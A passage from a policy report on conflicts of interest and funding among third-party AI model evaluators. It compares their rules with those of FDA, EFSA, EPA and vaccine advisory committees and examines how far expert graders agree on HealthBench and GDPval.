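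His first objection is that the checklist covers only jobs that staff hold during the evaluation. Somebody who left the provider last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually look back several years. PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper.

Bak-Coleman gives three examples. One person who worked on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on METR's spring report on four companies, including OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist does not list his recent job at OpenAI. Luke Hewitt had advised OpenAI on AI persuasion and contributed to its safety report on GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce study that tested the same model.

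The objection is right about the checklist but goes too far if it is meant to cover all of AEF-1, which also includes a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts. Talks about a job with the company under assessment are plainly relevant. Bak-Coleman learned of them from METR's own report, which disclosed them even though the checklist has no question about them. However, another evaluator might read the general duty more narrowly, and a checklist question about recent jobs and current offers would take a minute to answer.

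It is unclear whether disclosing job talks is enough. US federal officials generally may not work on a matter that affects a company they are negotiating with for a job. Kempf's findings about credit analysts and their future employers support such a rule. METR could easily follow it by moving an evaluator who is in job talks to an assessment of a different company until the talks end.

### Competitors' stakes

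The second objection is that AEF-1 bars control by the provider under evaluation but not by its competitors. OpenAI could control an evaluator that judges Anthropic, as long as the evaluator disclosed OpenAI's shares in it. Two professional associations of American heart specialists have stricter rules for writing treatment guidelines. They count a tie to the maker of a competing drug as relevant, and a panelist with such a tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects. In the Hopveus case, the EU's Court of Justice also treated a stake in a competing product as a conflict.

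Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded evaluators. Anthropic invested in Goodfire's $50 million funding round in April 2025. If Anthropic still owns shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but would not forbid the work. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and a small investor usually has very little.

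It is also not clear which way Anthropic's investment would bias Goodfire. Anthropic might benefit from an unflattering report on OpenAI, but as a shareholder it would also benefit if OpenAI were a satisfied customer of Goodfire. The risk to secrecy is clearer, because an evaluator partly owned by one AI company may see a rival's unreleased models. The Forum's letter goes further than AEF-1 by objecting to ownership by any leading AI company, but it does not specify whether a small shareholding counts as ownership.

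### Family, friends and colleagues

AEF-1 mentions shares that belong to an evaluator's spouse, equivalent partner or dependant. Bak-Coleman illustrates the gaps with an example of two siblings who start an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his sister his shares and leaves to set up an evaluation organisation, which their father's charity funds. While he is evaluating her company, she offers him a job at four times his salary. No specific question in the checklist would reveal any of these ties.

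The checklist should be able to catch even an exaggerated example like this one. Still, there are practical reasons to ask only about the household. Spouses usually share money and know what the other owns, while many people could not say which shares a brother or sister holds. The EU panel's declaration adds parents but also omits siblings. A simple remedy would be to ask evaluators about any relative's interest that they already know of, so they would not have to question their relatives.

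Friendships and working relationships are harder to cover. The field is so small that nearly everyone has worked with someone at a leading company, so readers would learn little from a list of every acquaintance. Embedding evaluators in a company, as with METR's six in Anthropic's offices, also creates new friendships. Kwak's account of cultural capture suggests that these everyday ties may affect judgement more than a cousin's shares do. Declarations only record such ties, but rotation and review by colleagues outside the company can limit their influence.

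### The hope of being invited back

Bak-Coleman's fourth objection is that AEF-1 cannot address an evaluator's hope of future access, because the standard applies to one evaluation at a time. Every evaluator without a legal right of access has this interest, so disclosing it would not help readers distinguish between evaluators.

METR has gone a long way to avoid depending on AI companies for money, so it is the clearest example of an evaluator that still depends on them for access. It accepts no funding from AI companies, and no donations made by employees of the leading ones or at those employees' direction. But it uses "significant free tokens" from the companies, meaning credits for running their models, in its evaluations, research and engineering. METR could buy some of these itself, but it cannot buy access to an unreleased model that a company declines to share. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*,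 a newsletter article, concludes that METR's financial independence "shifted the problem rather than solving it".

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* classes a grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as it lasts, but credits as only partly so, because the provider can withdraw them. The study applied these categories to 12 African evaluation projects and the joint tests of government AI safety institutes. It found that evaluators who designed a test but didn't control the resources to run it were never more than partly independent. This result follows partly from the study's definition of independence, which includes being able to continue without a provider's approval, but it describes METR's position well.

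*Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* more harshly describes evaluators as subordinate to the companies whose models they need. METR's published criticism of Anthropic is evidence that such evaluators can still criticise companies. The Forum's letter asks companies not to retaliate for unflattering conclusions, and retaliation would presumably include ending access. But a company rarely has to give a reason for not renewing an agreement, so retaliation would be hard to prove.

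### Donors with stakes in AI companies

The last of the five objections is that AEF-1 allows an evaluator's donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman had already traced many of these connections in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026). He found that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He made his diagrams with extensive help from AI and invited readers to report errors.

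METR's list of supporters supports part of this. It includes Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded, and grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor has been Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Schmidt and Dustin Moskovitz took part in it. Moskovitz is the main funder of Open Philanthropy, which gave METR's predecessor about $1.5 million in 2022, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. METR's ban on money from companies and their employees does not cover outside investors. METR also has donors with no obvious link to AI companies, such as the Pew Charitable Trusts.

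Transluce accepts money from employees of AI companies and publishes the amounts. Under its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, it reported that 32 per cent of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from those of OpenAI employees, all as unconditional donations. It took no money from the companies themselves. The policy permits paid evaluations, but Transluce had carried out none when it updated the policy in November 2026.

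The 38 per cent figure may understate Transluce's dependence on wealth from AI companies. The policy counts donors as employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave. A founder who left the company the week before, or an investor who never worked there, would not be counted. Transluce could correct this by also reporting donations from anyone with a large known stake in a developer. It would have to ask donors about their investments, which charities often prefer to avoid, but it already has to find out where they work.

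Bak-Coleman expects the reply that certain donors have moved their shares into charities and no longer profit from them. The transfer reduces the personal conflict, but the charity can give away more when its shares rise, so an evaluator that depends on its grants still has an indirect interest in the company's value. *EA as a Moloch Nobody Chose* describes a similar circle in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated AI risk as a priority. The movement's supporters joined AI companies, and some became rich and now fund organisations that oversee those companies.

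It is unclear which way such money would push a verdict. A donor may prefer a reassuring report because they own Anthropic shares, or expect an alarming one because they fund METR out of fear of AI, and the same donor may have both motives. Bak-Coleman worries mainly about industry influence, while *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their closeness to effective altruism. None of these sources shows that a donor changed a finding. Publishing donors' stakes would at least let readers compare the findings with the donors' interests.

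### One evaluator under four sets of rules

Under a test in METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, staff write down every potential conflict and what the person contributed, then ask whether publishing all of it would give a reasonable outsider "materially less trust in the assessment". METR would apply this test, for example, to an evaluator who left an AI company 18 months ago and sold her shares, but whose brother still has €50,000 worth, if she joined a team assessing the company's newest model. Many medical journals use the disclosure form of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which covers the previous 36 months, while the EU panel's declaration covers the previous five years.

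| Rules | Her old job | Her brother's shares | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | No question covers it | No question covers them | She can take part; the general duty may still require disclosure |
| METR's policy | Counts if it would reduce a reasonable outsider's trust | Count on the same condition | METR limits her role or discloses the ties |
| Medical journals | Declared | No specific question, but personal relationships can count as conflicts | She can publish, with a declaration |
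| EU scientific panel | Declared | Not covered | She can join; officials may keep her off cases about the company |

None of the four bodies would automatically exclude her. The EU panel, the only one with an official role in regulation, would learn about her old job but perhaps never about the shares. METR's test is the broadest because it has no time limit and isn't limited to listed relatives. Its weakness is that METR's staff have to imagine how a reasonable outsider would react, and people who have worked in AI for years may underestimate how much a brother's shares would concern somebody who hasn't. METR could ask a few outsiders to apply the test to anonymized cases.

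Small changes to Anna's situation would change how the rules apply to her. If she had left the company 40 months ago, she would no longer have to report the job on the medical journals' form, but she would still have to report it to PNAS and the EU panel. If the shares belonged to her husband, AEF-1's disclosure rule and the EU declaration would cover them, and Transluce would have to take her off the evaluation if it judged the holding significant. If she were considering an offer to return to the company, she could still answer no to AEF-1's employment question.

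### The argument from a small field

Most of Bak-Coleman's objections to the current rules concern disclosure. Asking about recent jobs, siblings' shares and donors' investments removes nobody from the field, although a few donors may object. Defenders of the rules can reply that few people understand the most advanced models, and that most of those who do have worked for, advised or taken money from an AI company. Charnock and colleagues reject a blanket ban on people with past ties for this reason, but it does not answer the objections about disclosure.

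A rule that excluded people only from evaluating their own former employer would be manageable, since someone who had left OpenAI could still assess Anthropic. Combined with the heart specialists' rule on competitors, it would be much stricter. The leading AI companies all compete with one another, so anyone who had recently left one of them would be unable to judge any of them. Bak-Coleman's first two objections are each reasonable, but excluding people on both grounds would remove many of the best-qualified candidates. The heart specialists' compromise could be adapted to let people with recent ties run tests and explain the company's systems, but leave the conclusions to colleagues without such ties.

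Recusal only works for conflicts that belong to individuals. If the whole organisation depends on one donor or on one company's goodwill, every colleague who could step in has the same conflict. Much of AEF-1, and much of the criticism of it, deals with personal ties because those are easier to list. The only way to handle an organisation's dependence is to change who pays it and who decides whether it may evaluate again.

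Calling an evaluator independent because it meets weak rules also carries a risk. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. For example, a company facing a lawsuit could point to a completed checklist as evidence that it acted responsibly. The Forum acknowledges in its letter that its conditions are incomplete and that AEF-1 is only an early example of what the field needs.

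### Who should pay

Anthropic, which pays Accenture directly, has said that evaluators need better funding arrangements. Direct payment invites developers to shop around for evaluators, as issuers did for credit ratings before 2008. Accreditation by an outside body could set a minimum standard of quality, but developers would still choose their evaluators. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), an article in Fortune, discusses who audits the AI auditors. It discloses that Desai's own firm sells the accredited services she is writing about, and Bak-Coleman wants this kind of disclosure from evaluators.

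Philanthropy has paid for much of the independent assessment of AI so far. Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls this funding unpredictable and insufficient. METR's recent fundraising suggests that a well-known evaluator can raise enough from donations, but smaller ones may not. Under the plan, leading AI companies would pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, would convene its founding members to provide the initial money.

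Pooling funds reduces each company's influence over an evaluator. If five companies contribute equally, one that dislikes a report can withdraw only a fifth of the money, and it cannot redirect the rest. But the companies still share an interest in cheap, lenient assessments, and pooling could make this problem worse if the industry's association chose the evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. This would give evaluators some independence from the companies they assess, though how much would depend largely on who appointed the clearinghouse's board.

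A compulsory levy goes further, because companies cannot stop paying when they dislike a result. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency gets most of its money from fees on the banks it supervises, and listed American companies pay for the board that oversees their auditors. Levies can fail if companies can choose their regulator. Before 2008, American lenders could move to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which also relied on fees. A US Senate inquiry found that one lender, Washington Mutual, provided 12 to 15 per cent of the agency's revenue. The agency supervised it weakly until it collapsed. An AI levy would fall on even fewer companies, so the largest might pay a third of the total. That would be tolerable only if the company had to pay whichever evaluator the authority chose.

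Governments can also pay evaluators from taxes. METR already receives money from Britain's AI Security Institute, and a contract with the European AI Office provides a small part of its income. Tax funding doesn't depend on companies' profits, but it does depend on ministers, who may want to protect a national champion or cut the budget. An evaluator funded by several governments would be less exposed to any one of them.

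For the most advanced models, a levy seems the best of these options, provided a public body sets the amount and assigns the evaluators. The levy needs legislation, which could also give evaluators a right of access. The pooled fund could start sooner because it needs only the companies' agreement, but the evaluators it funds would still depend on each company to invite them back.

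## Advisory committees on medicines, vaccines and the environment

Conflict-of-interest rules for AI evaluators are based on the assumption that a tie to a company can change an expert's verdict. No AI panel has voted often enough to test this, but the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on medicines have cast thousands of votes, which researchers can compare with members' financial interests. Governments have also replaced the experts on older committees, citing conflicts of interest, which has not yet happened to AI panels.

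### Ties and votes on new medicines

A company (the "sponsor") that wants to sell a new drug applies to the FDA. The agency may ask a committee of outside experts to discuss the evidence in public and vote on questions such as whether to approve the drug, but the agency makes the decision. Pham-Kanter (2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011, comparing members who had financial interests in the affected companies with members who had none.

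Her results are odds ratios. The odds of a favourable vote are its probability divided by the probability of an unfavourable one, and a ratio of 1 means no difference from members without ties. The last column below converts each ratio into votes, assuming that members without ties favour the sponsor 60 per cent of the time.

| Member's ties | Odds ratio | Probability of a gap this large by chance | Favourable votes |
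|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 3% | 69% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 48% | 64% |
| Advisory board of the sponsor only | 4.97 | 0.5% | 88% |

*How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (Milbank Memorial Fund, 2014) reports Pham-Kanter's finding that committee members with financial ties only to a product's sponsor were more likely to vote in the sponsor's favour. This was true of members who owned part of the sponsor alone or gave paid talks for it alone, and those on its advisory boards were much more likely to favour it. Members with interests in both the sponsor and its competitors voted much like those with none. Two earlier studies, one of them commissioned by the FDA, found no significant relationship between financial interests and voting, but Pham-Kanter analysed far more votes.

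The comparison cannot show that money changed anyone's mind. A company may invite experts onto its advisory board because they already think well of its approach, and those experts might have voted for the drug anyway. Puig and Strezhnev dealt with this problem in arbitration by assigning sides at random, but nobody has randomly assigned drug company contracts. Financial ties may also correlate with expertise, so *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016) uses a voting model to estimate each member's skill separately from bias.

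The reassuring result about members with several ties is the least secure. Pham-Kanter told Relias Media that these members may depend less on any single company, or may have more expertise or be more sceptical to begin with. The difference between 1.16 and 1.49 may also be due to chance. A rough calculation from the published figures, treating the two estimates as independent, suggests that a gap at least this large would appear more than a third of the time even if both kinds of tie had the same effect. Pham-Kanter also warned that experts with one tie might seek out others to make themselves look unbiased.

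Even if ties to competing companies balance out for drug advisers, they may not for AI advisers. Approving one company's drug can hurt its rivals, but an AI panel often considers questions on which all the companies want the same answer, such as how dangerous a model must be before the law requires extra precautions. On those questions, contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would all give an adviser a reason to favor the same answer.

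### Why biased votes may not change outcomes

At the median FDA meeting, about 13 per cent of participants had declared a conflict, which is equivalent to two members of a committee of 15. If both had ties only to the sponsor, the nine-point difference in the table would add about a fifth of a favourable vote on average. If both sat on the sponsor's advisory boards, the increase would be just over half a vote. Effects of this size can change the result of a close vote but rarely that of a lopsided one. These estimates exclude any influence the two members have on their colleagues during the discussion.

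This may be why Joseph Golec and James Cooper found little effect on committees' decisions. They used share prices as a benchmark, according to *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015). Investors see almost the same evidence as the committee, so a biased committee should surprise them more often. Committees with conflicted members made up most of the sample but produced only 42 per cent of the surprising approvals.

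The benchmark is flawed because investors who knew about members' ties could have allowed for them in advance. The raw figures are also less reassuring than the conclusion. Committees whose conflicts favoured the drug recommended approval 80 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for committees without conflicts. But the FDA itself approved 90 per cent of the drugs reviewed by the first group and 71 per cent of those reviewed by the second, so the first group may simply have reviewed better drugs.

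Khan, Elsolh and colleagues (2021), in *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration*, found no significant predictors of votes on the gastrointestinal drugs committee. A single committee holds few meetings, so such a study could easily miss a moderate bias.

### Money that arrives later

Advisers who declare their interests before a meeting cannot include payments they have not yet been offered. In 2018 the journal Science found "widespread after-the-fact payments or research support" from drug companies to experts who had advised the FDA to approve their products, according to Axios (2018). *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports that 66 of 107 physicians received such payments or support.

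Axios described the advisers as "getting rewarded", which goes further than the evidence. Companies want to work with the leading specialists in a disease, and the FDA wants the same specialists on its committees. Showing that payments were rewards would require comparing later payments to members who voted for and against the same drug. But even without a promise, an adviser who knows how common such payments are may hesitate to vote against a likely future funder. The FDA's form covers jobs and contracts under negotiation, which AEF-1's checklist leaves out. Only a cooling-off period after service, however, would address an offer that comes six months later.

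Members who represent the public can have ties to industry that the usual disclosure forms miss. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined 234 committee meetings held between 2013 and 2022. At 38 per cent of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. At 11 per cent, the group took money from the sponsor of the drug under review.

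Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether these representatives voted differently. They note that the relevant section of the FDA's disclosure form, headed "Other Involvements", takes up about 2 per cent of the form and does not mention advocacy groups. An AI panel that reserves seats for users or civil society would have to ask who funds a member's organisation as well as who pays the member.

### Waivers and the cost of exclusion

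American law generally bars committee members from joining meetings that could affect their own financial interests or those of a spouse or child. As GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) explains, the FDA can waive this ban if the interest is too small to affect the member's integrity, or if the need for the member outweighs the conflict. It must publish the interest and its reasons for the waiver at least 15 days before the meeting. The agency can also admit members whose relationships create only an appearance of bias, but it does not publish those authorisations.

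In January 2025, for example, a member of a committee on pain drugs owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing firms. The FDA granted a waiver because it needed the member's expertise and the stock made up less than 5 per cent of the member's investments outside real estate.

Waivers are now uncommon. Between June 2018 and September 2024 the FDA's drug committees, apart from those on opioids, sent 2,566 invitations to meetings. About 5 per cent (123) led to recusals and 2 per cent (51) to waivers. The cancer committee received 24 of the waivers. Conflicts on AI panels may be similarly concentrated in the few questions that only people close to the leading companies can answer.

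GAO found two weaknesses in the system. The FDA relies on what members disclose and does not check other sources. It also withdrew its public guidance on how it judges financial conflicts in 2019 and had not replaced it by March 2026, more than 13 years after Congress required new guidance. The published reasons for a waiver are less useful if nobody outside the agency knows what standard the FDA applied.

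Congress tightened the rules in 2007 by capping the number of waivers. Citeline's *Conflict Over Conflicts* reported that the FDA had persistent trouble recruiting advisers, especially after this change. Congress removed the cap in 2012. In *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, Cooper and Golec found that the exclusions caused a sharp drop in members' average expertise. Votes for approval went up, though one would expect them to fall if conflicted members had been pushing weak drugs through.

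Comparing the years before and after a law leaves other explanations open, such as a change in the drugs that reached the committees. Cooper and Golec's result also conflicts with Pham-Kanter's on whether ties matter at all. But the two studies support compatible rules. An agency could exclude people who sit on the sponsor's advisory board, the tie most strongly associated with votes, and grant published waivers for weaker ties when it can't find anyone else with the expertise.

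### The European Food Safety Authority

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses pesticides, food additives and genetically modified crops for the EU. Its executive director proposes members for its scientific panels from an open call, and its management board appoints them. For years members served three-year terms and could sit on the same panel for no more than three in a row, which left at least a third of the seats for newcomers on average. Terms have lasted five years since July 2024, so two terms now take ten years, one more than three terms used to.

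EFSA tightened its interest rules in 2017 after years of pressure from the European Parliament, which had delayed approval of the agency's accounts in 2012. Members declare interests from the previous five years, and EFSA publishes the declarations. They may not hold investments in companies that the agency's work affects. A two-year cooling-off period follows employment or consultancy for a company in the panel's field. No more than a quarter of the research budget a member manages may come from private sources.

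These rules are stricter than those of the EU's AI panel, which has neither a cooling-off period nor a fixed limit on research funding. Even so, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted 46 per cent of EFSA's panel members as having financial ties to regulated companies in 2017. Its definition of a conflict was broader than EFSA's, which depends on whether an interest overlaps with the particular panel's work. EFSA could therefore appoint an animal feed expert who had consulted for a chemical company about something else. Corporate Europe Observatory's definition would count that tie as a conflict, but it would also exclude people from panels that never deal with the company's products.

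The fixed thresholds also make it harder for an official to remove an expert whose opinions they dislike, and let experts check in advance whether they are eligible. The 25 per cent limit is arbitrary, since nobody has shown that bias begins there, but it is the same for everyone.

### The Environmental Protection Agency's ban on its own grantees

On 31 October 2017 Scott Pruitt, head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), barred scientists who held EPA research grants from serving on its advisory committees. He said members of three committees had received about $77 million in such grants over three years, and argued that advisers should be independent of the agency. The directive exempted grant holders who worked for state, tribal or local governments.

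Pruitt's argument has some basis, since an adviser who relies on an agency for research money has a reason to please it. Members of the EU's AI panel may likewise want to please the Commission, which gives out paid tasks. But the directive had no equivalent ban on industry money. A university toxicologist with an EPA grant had to give up the grant or the seat, while a scientist employed by a chemical company could serve. Critics added that researchers win EPA grants in open competition and do not profit when the agency tightens or loosens a standard.

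Three federal courts ruled against the EPA in 2020 over its ban on grantees serving on its advisory committees. A judge in New York struck down the ban because the agency had failed to explain the change. The federal appeals court in Boston revived a separate challenge, ruling that judges could review whether the directive left the committees fairly balanced. The appeals court in Washington found that the EPA had ignored existing government ethics rules, which generally allowed grantees to serve. The agency did not appeal further and stopped applying the ban. None of these courts decided whether grants bias advice, and a directive with better reasons might have survived.

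The replacements continued after the courts' rulings. In March 2021 Michael Regan, the next administration's EPA head, dismissed all the members of the agency's two main scientific committees, more than 40 people, and invited applications for their seats. He said the committees needed a reset after Pruitt's interference. In January 2025 the returning Trump administration dismissed the members of both committees again. Each side could say it was restoring scientific integrity. A panel replaced at every change of government will struggle to persuade the losing side that its advice is independent.

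### The dismissal of the vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, on who should receive which vaccines. Its recommendations influence insurance coverage once the CDC adopts them. The committee also decides which vaccines a federal programme provides for children.

On 9 June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of the vaccine advisory committee ACIP and then appointed replacements, according to Georgetown CCF's *Court order presses pause on new ACIP committee* (2026). Kennedy, a longtime critic of vaccines, wrote that persistent conflicts of interest had turned the committee into "little more than a rubber stamp" and that a clean sweep would restore public trust. His department also gave a more political reason, that the previous administration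 had appointed all 17 members and the new one could not otherwise have chosen a majority until 2028. The dismissals therefore removed the delay that staggered terms are meant to cause.

Critics replied that the committee already managed conflicts because members declared their ties and abstained from votes that affected them. Genevieve Kanter and other researchers reported in the medical journal JAMA in August 2025 that the share of members declaring a conflict had fallen from 43 per cent in 2000 to 5 per cent in 2024. Kennedy did not accuse each of the 17 members of a specific conflict. Two of his first appointees, Robert Malone and Martin Kulldorff, had been paid expert witnesses in lawsuits against the vaccine maker Merck. Those payments do not prove bias, but a rule against financial conflicts should cover them.

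The new committee voted in 2025 to remove the preservative thimerosal from flu vaccines, and downgraded recommendations for Covid-19 vaccines and newborn hepatitis B vaccines. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommended for children without consulting even the new committee. The government argued in *Defendants Response to Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that the law did not require this consultation, and that the new committee was fairly balanced.

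The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had sued. Before ruling, the judge asked whether the vaccine committee was still covered by the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the 1972 law that requires federal advisory committees to be balanced. *Scheduling Order* (Murphy, 2026) cited a Supreme Court opinion that a similar body had ceased to be an advisory committee once Congress let it issue binding recommendations. The medical groups answered that the vaccine committee's recommendations take effect only if the CDC adopts them, according to *Defendants Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026). Under the reasoning in the Supreme Court opinion, an AI panel could also lose the law's protection if it gained the power to issue binding recommendations.

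On 16 March 2026 Murphy ruled mostly for the medical groups. After reviewing the appointees' qualifications one by one, he blocked 13 of them from serving, suspended the new committee's votes and blocked the January changes. Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*, reports that Murphy found Kennedy had picked "distinctly unqualified" people for a committee of vaccine experts. Groom Law Group's *Court stays the updated childhood vaccine recommendations* quotes Murphy's criticism that Kennedy had replaced the old members without "the rigorous screening" that had been usual.

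The government appealed only the block on the 13 appointees. At a hearing on 6 October, the chief judge of the appeals court said Murphy's order did not explain why the law allowed him to block them. Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers* reports that one judge could not tell what authority the order relied on. A court may therefore agree that a government has packed a committee but doubt that judges can suspend its members.

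Meanwhile the country has had no working committee. By the October hearing, the committee had not met since the ruling and had cancelled two meetings. IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026), published by one of the groups that sued, describes unsettled questions, including whether to offer infants an extra early dose during the current measles outbreak. Professional societies have issued their own advice, but they cannot decide what the federal children's programme covers. In June, Kennedy's department gave the committee a new charter that narrowed its role in recommending vaccines. The department is accepting nominations for new members until 31 December 2026.

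### Protection from capture or political control

Conflict-of-interest rules can protect a panel from capture by industry, and they can also give a government a respectable reason to remove experts whose advice it dislikes. The Federal Advisory Committee Act recognises both dangers. It requires safeguards so that advice is not "inappropriately influenced by the appointing authority or by any special interest". The stated reason cannot distinguish the two uses, because a government that wants control will also talk about conflicts. The design of the rule gives better evidence:

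| Feature | EFSA's rules | EPA directive, 2017 | Vaccine committee, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties that count | Set kinds and amounts of industry money | EPA grants, with no matching ban on industry money | Ties to vaccine makers, as a general accusation |
| Who is excluded | Experts over the limits | Most holders of EPA grants | All 17 members, whatever their ties |
| Check on new members | Open call and the same published limits | The same one-sided ban | A judge found no rigorous screening |

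The most informative safeguard is to apply the same conflict-of-interest test to departing members and their replacements. A government that dismisses members for their ties can publish both groups' declarations, so that anyone can count whether conflicts have fallen. A requirement to give a reason for each removal would also have made it much harder for Kennedy to dismiss all 17 members, since he would have had to name a disqualifying tie for each one.

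The health secretary or the head of the FDA can remove FDA advisers only for good cause, which can include a bias that prevents objective advice. But either official could call an unwelcome opinion a bias. An ethics office or tribunal that does not appoint the members would be a better judge of good cause. Existing members could also stay until their successors have passed the same checks, so that a purge or lawsuit does not leave the panel unable to meet.

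A government can also bypass a committee without changing its members by consulting other people instead. In 2025 the FDA held five meetings of what it calls expert panels, roundtables that officials say fall outside the Federal Advisory Committee Act. Official committees would be harder to bypass if agencies had to consult them before certain decisions and publicly explain any departure from their advice.

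Rules that allow dismissal only for good cause would not protect members of the EU's AI panel when their terms end in 2028, because the Commission could replace them without dismissing anyone. If the Commission published its reasons for refusing to reappoint a member, outsiders could at least see whether it had applied its conflict-of-interest rules evenly.

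## Expert graders whose standards shift: HealthBench, GDPval and exam marking

An FDA adviser votes on a handful of drugs a year, while a physician paid to grade AI answers may make hundreds of decisions. Graders rarely gain from a particular result, so capture is a smaller worry than drift in their judgement. Developers use graders' scores to compare each model with the one before it, and a drift of a few points can be mistaken for progress or hide real progress.

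### Physicians and HealthBench

OpenAI published HealthBench in May 2025 to test how well AI models handle conversations about health. It recruited 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries, who wrote the marking criteria. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar test in Chinese, reports that HealthBench has 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. A criterion might award points for telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance, or deduct them for suggesting a dangerous dose. A model's score is the points it earns as a share of the points available.

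An older OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, grades each new model instead of physicians. It reads the answers and decides which criteria they meet. To check its grading, OpenAI had physicians make the same kind of decision for 34 widely used criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed the resulting 60,896 decisions by 186 physicians. Nearly every case had two graders, and physicians disagreed in 22.5 per cent of cases. They judged a criterion to be met 77 per cent of the time, so two physicians deciding at random at that rate would have disagreed in about 35 per cent of cases.

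GPT-4.1, the automatic grader, agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. OpenAI checked this across seven themes, such as emergency referrals. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that the grader matched or beat the average physician in five themes and didn't rank in the bottom third in any.

Differences in physicians' leniency accounted for only 2.4 per cent of the variation in their decisions, and differences between criteria for 15.8 per cent. The remaining 81.8 per cent depended on the particular case. Physicians agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers but disagreed about borderline ones. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when a conversation was ambiguous or lacked information, but no higher when medicine had no settled answer. Clearer and more complete cases might therefore reduce disagreement, though ambiguity and missing information explained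 only about 3 per cent of the variation.

Even a 2.4 per cent share matters when few people grade. It corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points, so a fairly lenient physician's pass rate is about 7 points higher than an average one's. Across 100 physicians, such differences average out to less than a point. But Borgohain and Mariathas treat each physician's leniency as constant. If all the physicians had become more lenient together, the analysis would not have shown it, and adding more physicians would not have removed the effect.

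### Professionals and GDPval

OpenAI's other large test of 2025, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), covers office work in 44 occupations, from nursing to film editing. The company recruited professionals with at least four years' experience and an average of 14. Applicants had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz, and fewer than one in ten contributed tasks. OpenAI gives no total, but a minimum of five people per occupation implies at least 220.

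Each GDPval task came from an expert's own work and consisted of a request, usually with reference files, and the finished product. Each of the 1,320 tasks went through an average of five human reviews. OpenAI's researchers chose the first reviewers from the experts whose tasks they thought best, and the most skilled reviewers then helped find and promote others. This probably kept standards uniform, but it let the researchers' early preferences influence who judged later tasks.

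Other experts in the same occupation graded the work by comparing unlabelled pieces, including the human professional's. OpenAI used 220 tasks, with three attempts by each model and three graders per attempt, or 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, so grading one model took about as many hours as a person works in a year. That is a strong reason to use an automatic grader, though Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts.

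The experts agreed with one another 71 per cent of the time and with the automatic grader 66 per cent of the time. Both figures count it as half an agreement when one grader declares a tie and the other picks a winner. Two graders choosing at random between a win, a loss and a tie would score 56 per cent, so the experts' agreement was only 15 points above chance. When new experts re-examined tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they preferred its work to the human's in 23 per cent of their ratings.

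GDPval's graders compare a model's work with a professional's, which offers some protection against drift. If a grader becomes stricter about everything, both pieces of work are affected and the change largely cancels out. It does not cancel out if graders start to care about different things. Claude Opus 4.1 did best on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy, so graders who paid more attention to layout would have favoured Claude. OpenAI also could not fully hide which model had produced the work, since Grok, for example, sometimes mentioned its own name.

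### What agreement with an automatic grader means

The studies measure agreement in different ways, so only figures in the same row of this table are comparable. F1 gives equal weight to criteria that an answer meets and criteria it doesn't, and equals 1 when two graders always agree. Tau compares two rankings, and equals 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they are identical.

| Material | Measure | Experts with one another | Automatic grading with experts |
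|---|---|---|---|
| 52 HealthBench cases in English, rechecked for a Japanese version | F1 | 0.728 | 0.667 to 0.674 |
| GDPval tasks | Agreement, with half credit for ties | 71% | 66% |
| Clinical AI outputs, experiments 1 to 4 | Median tau | 0.47 to 0.57 | 0.34 to 0.44 |
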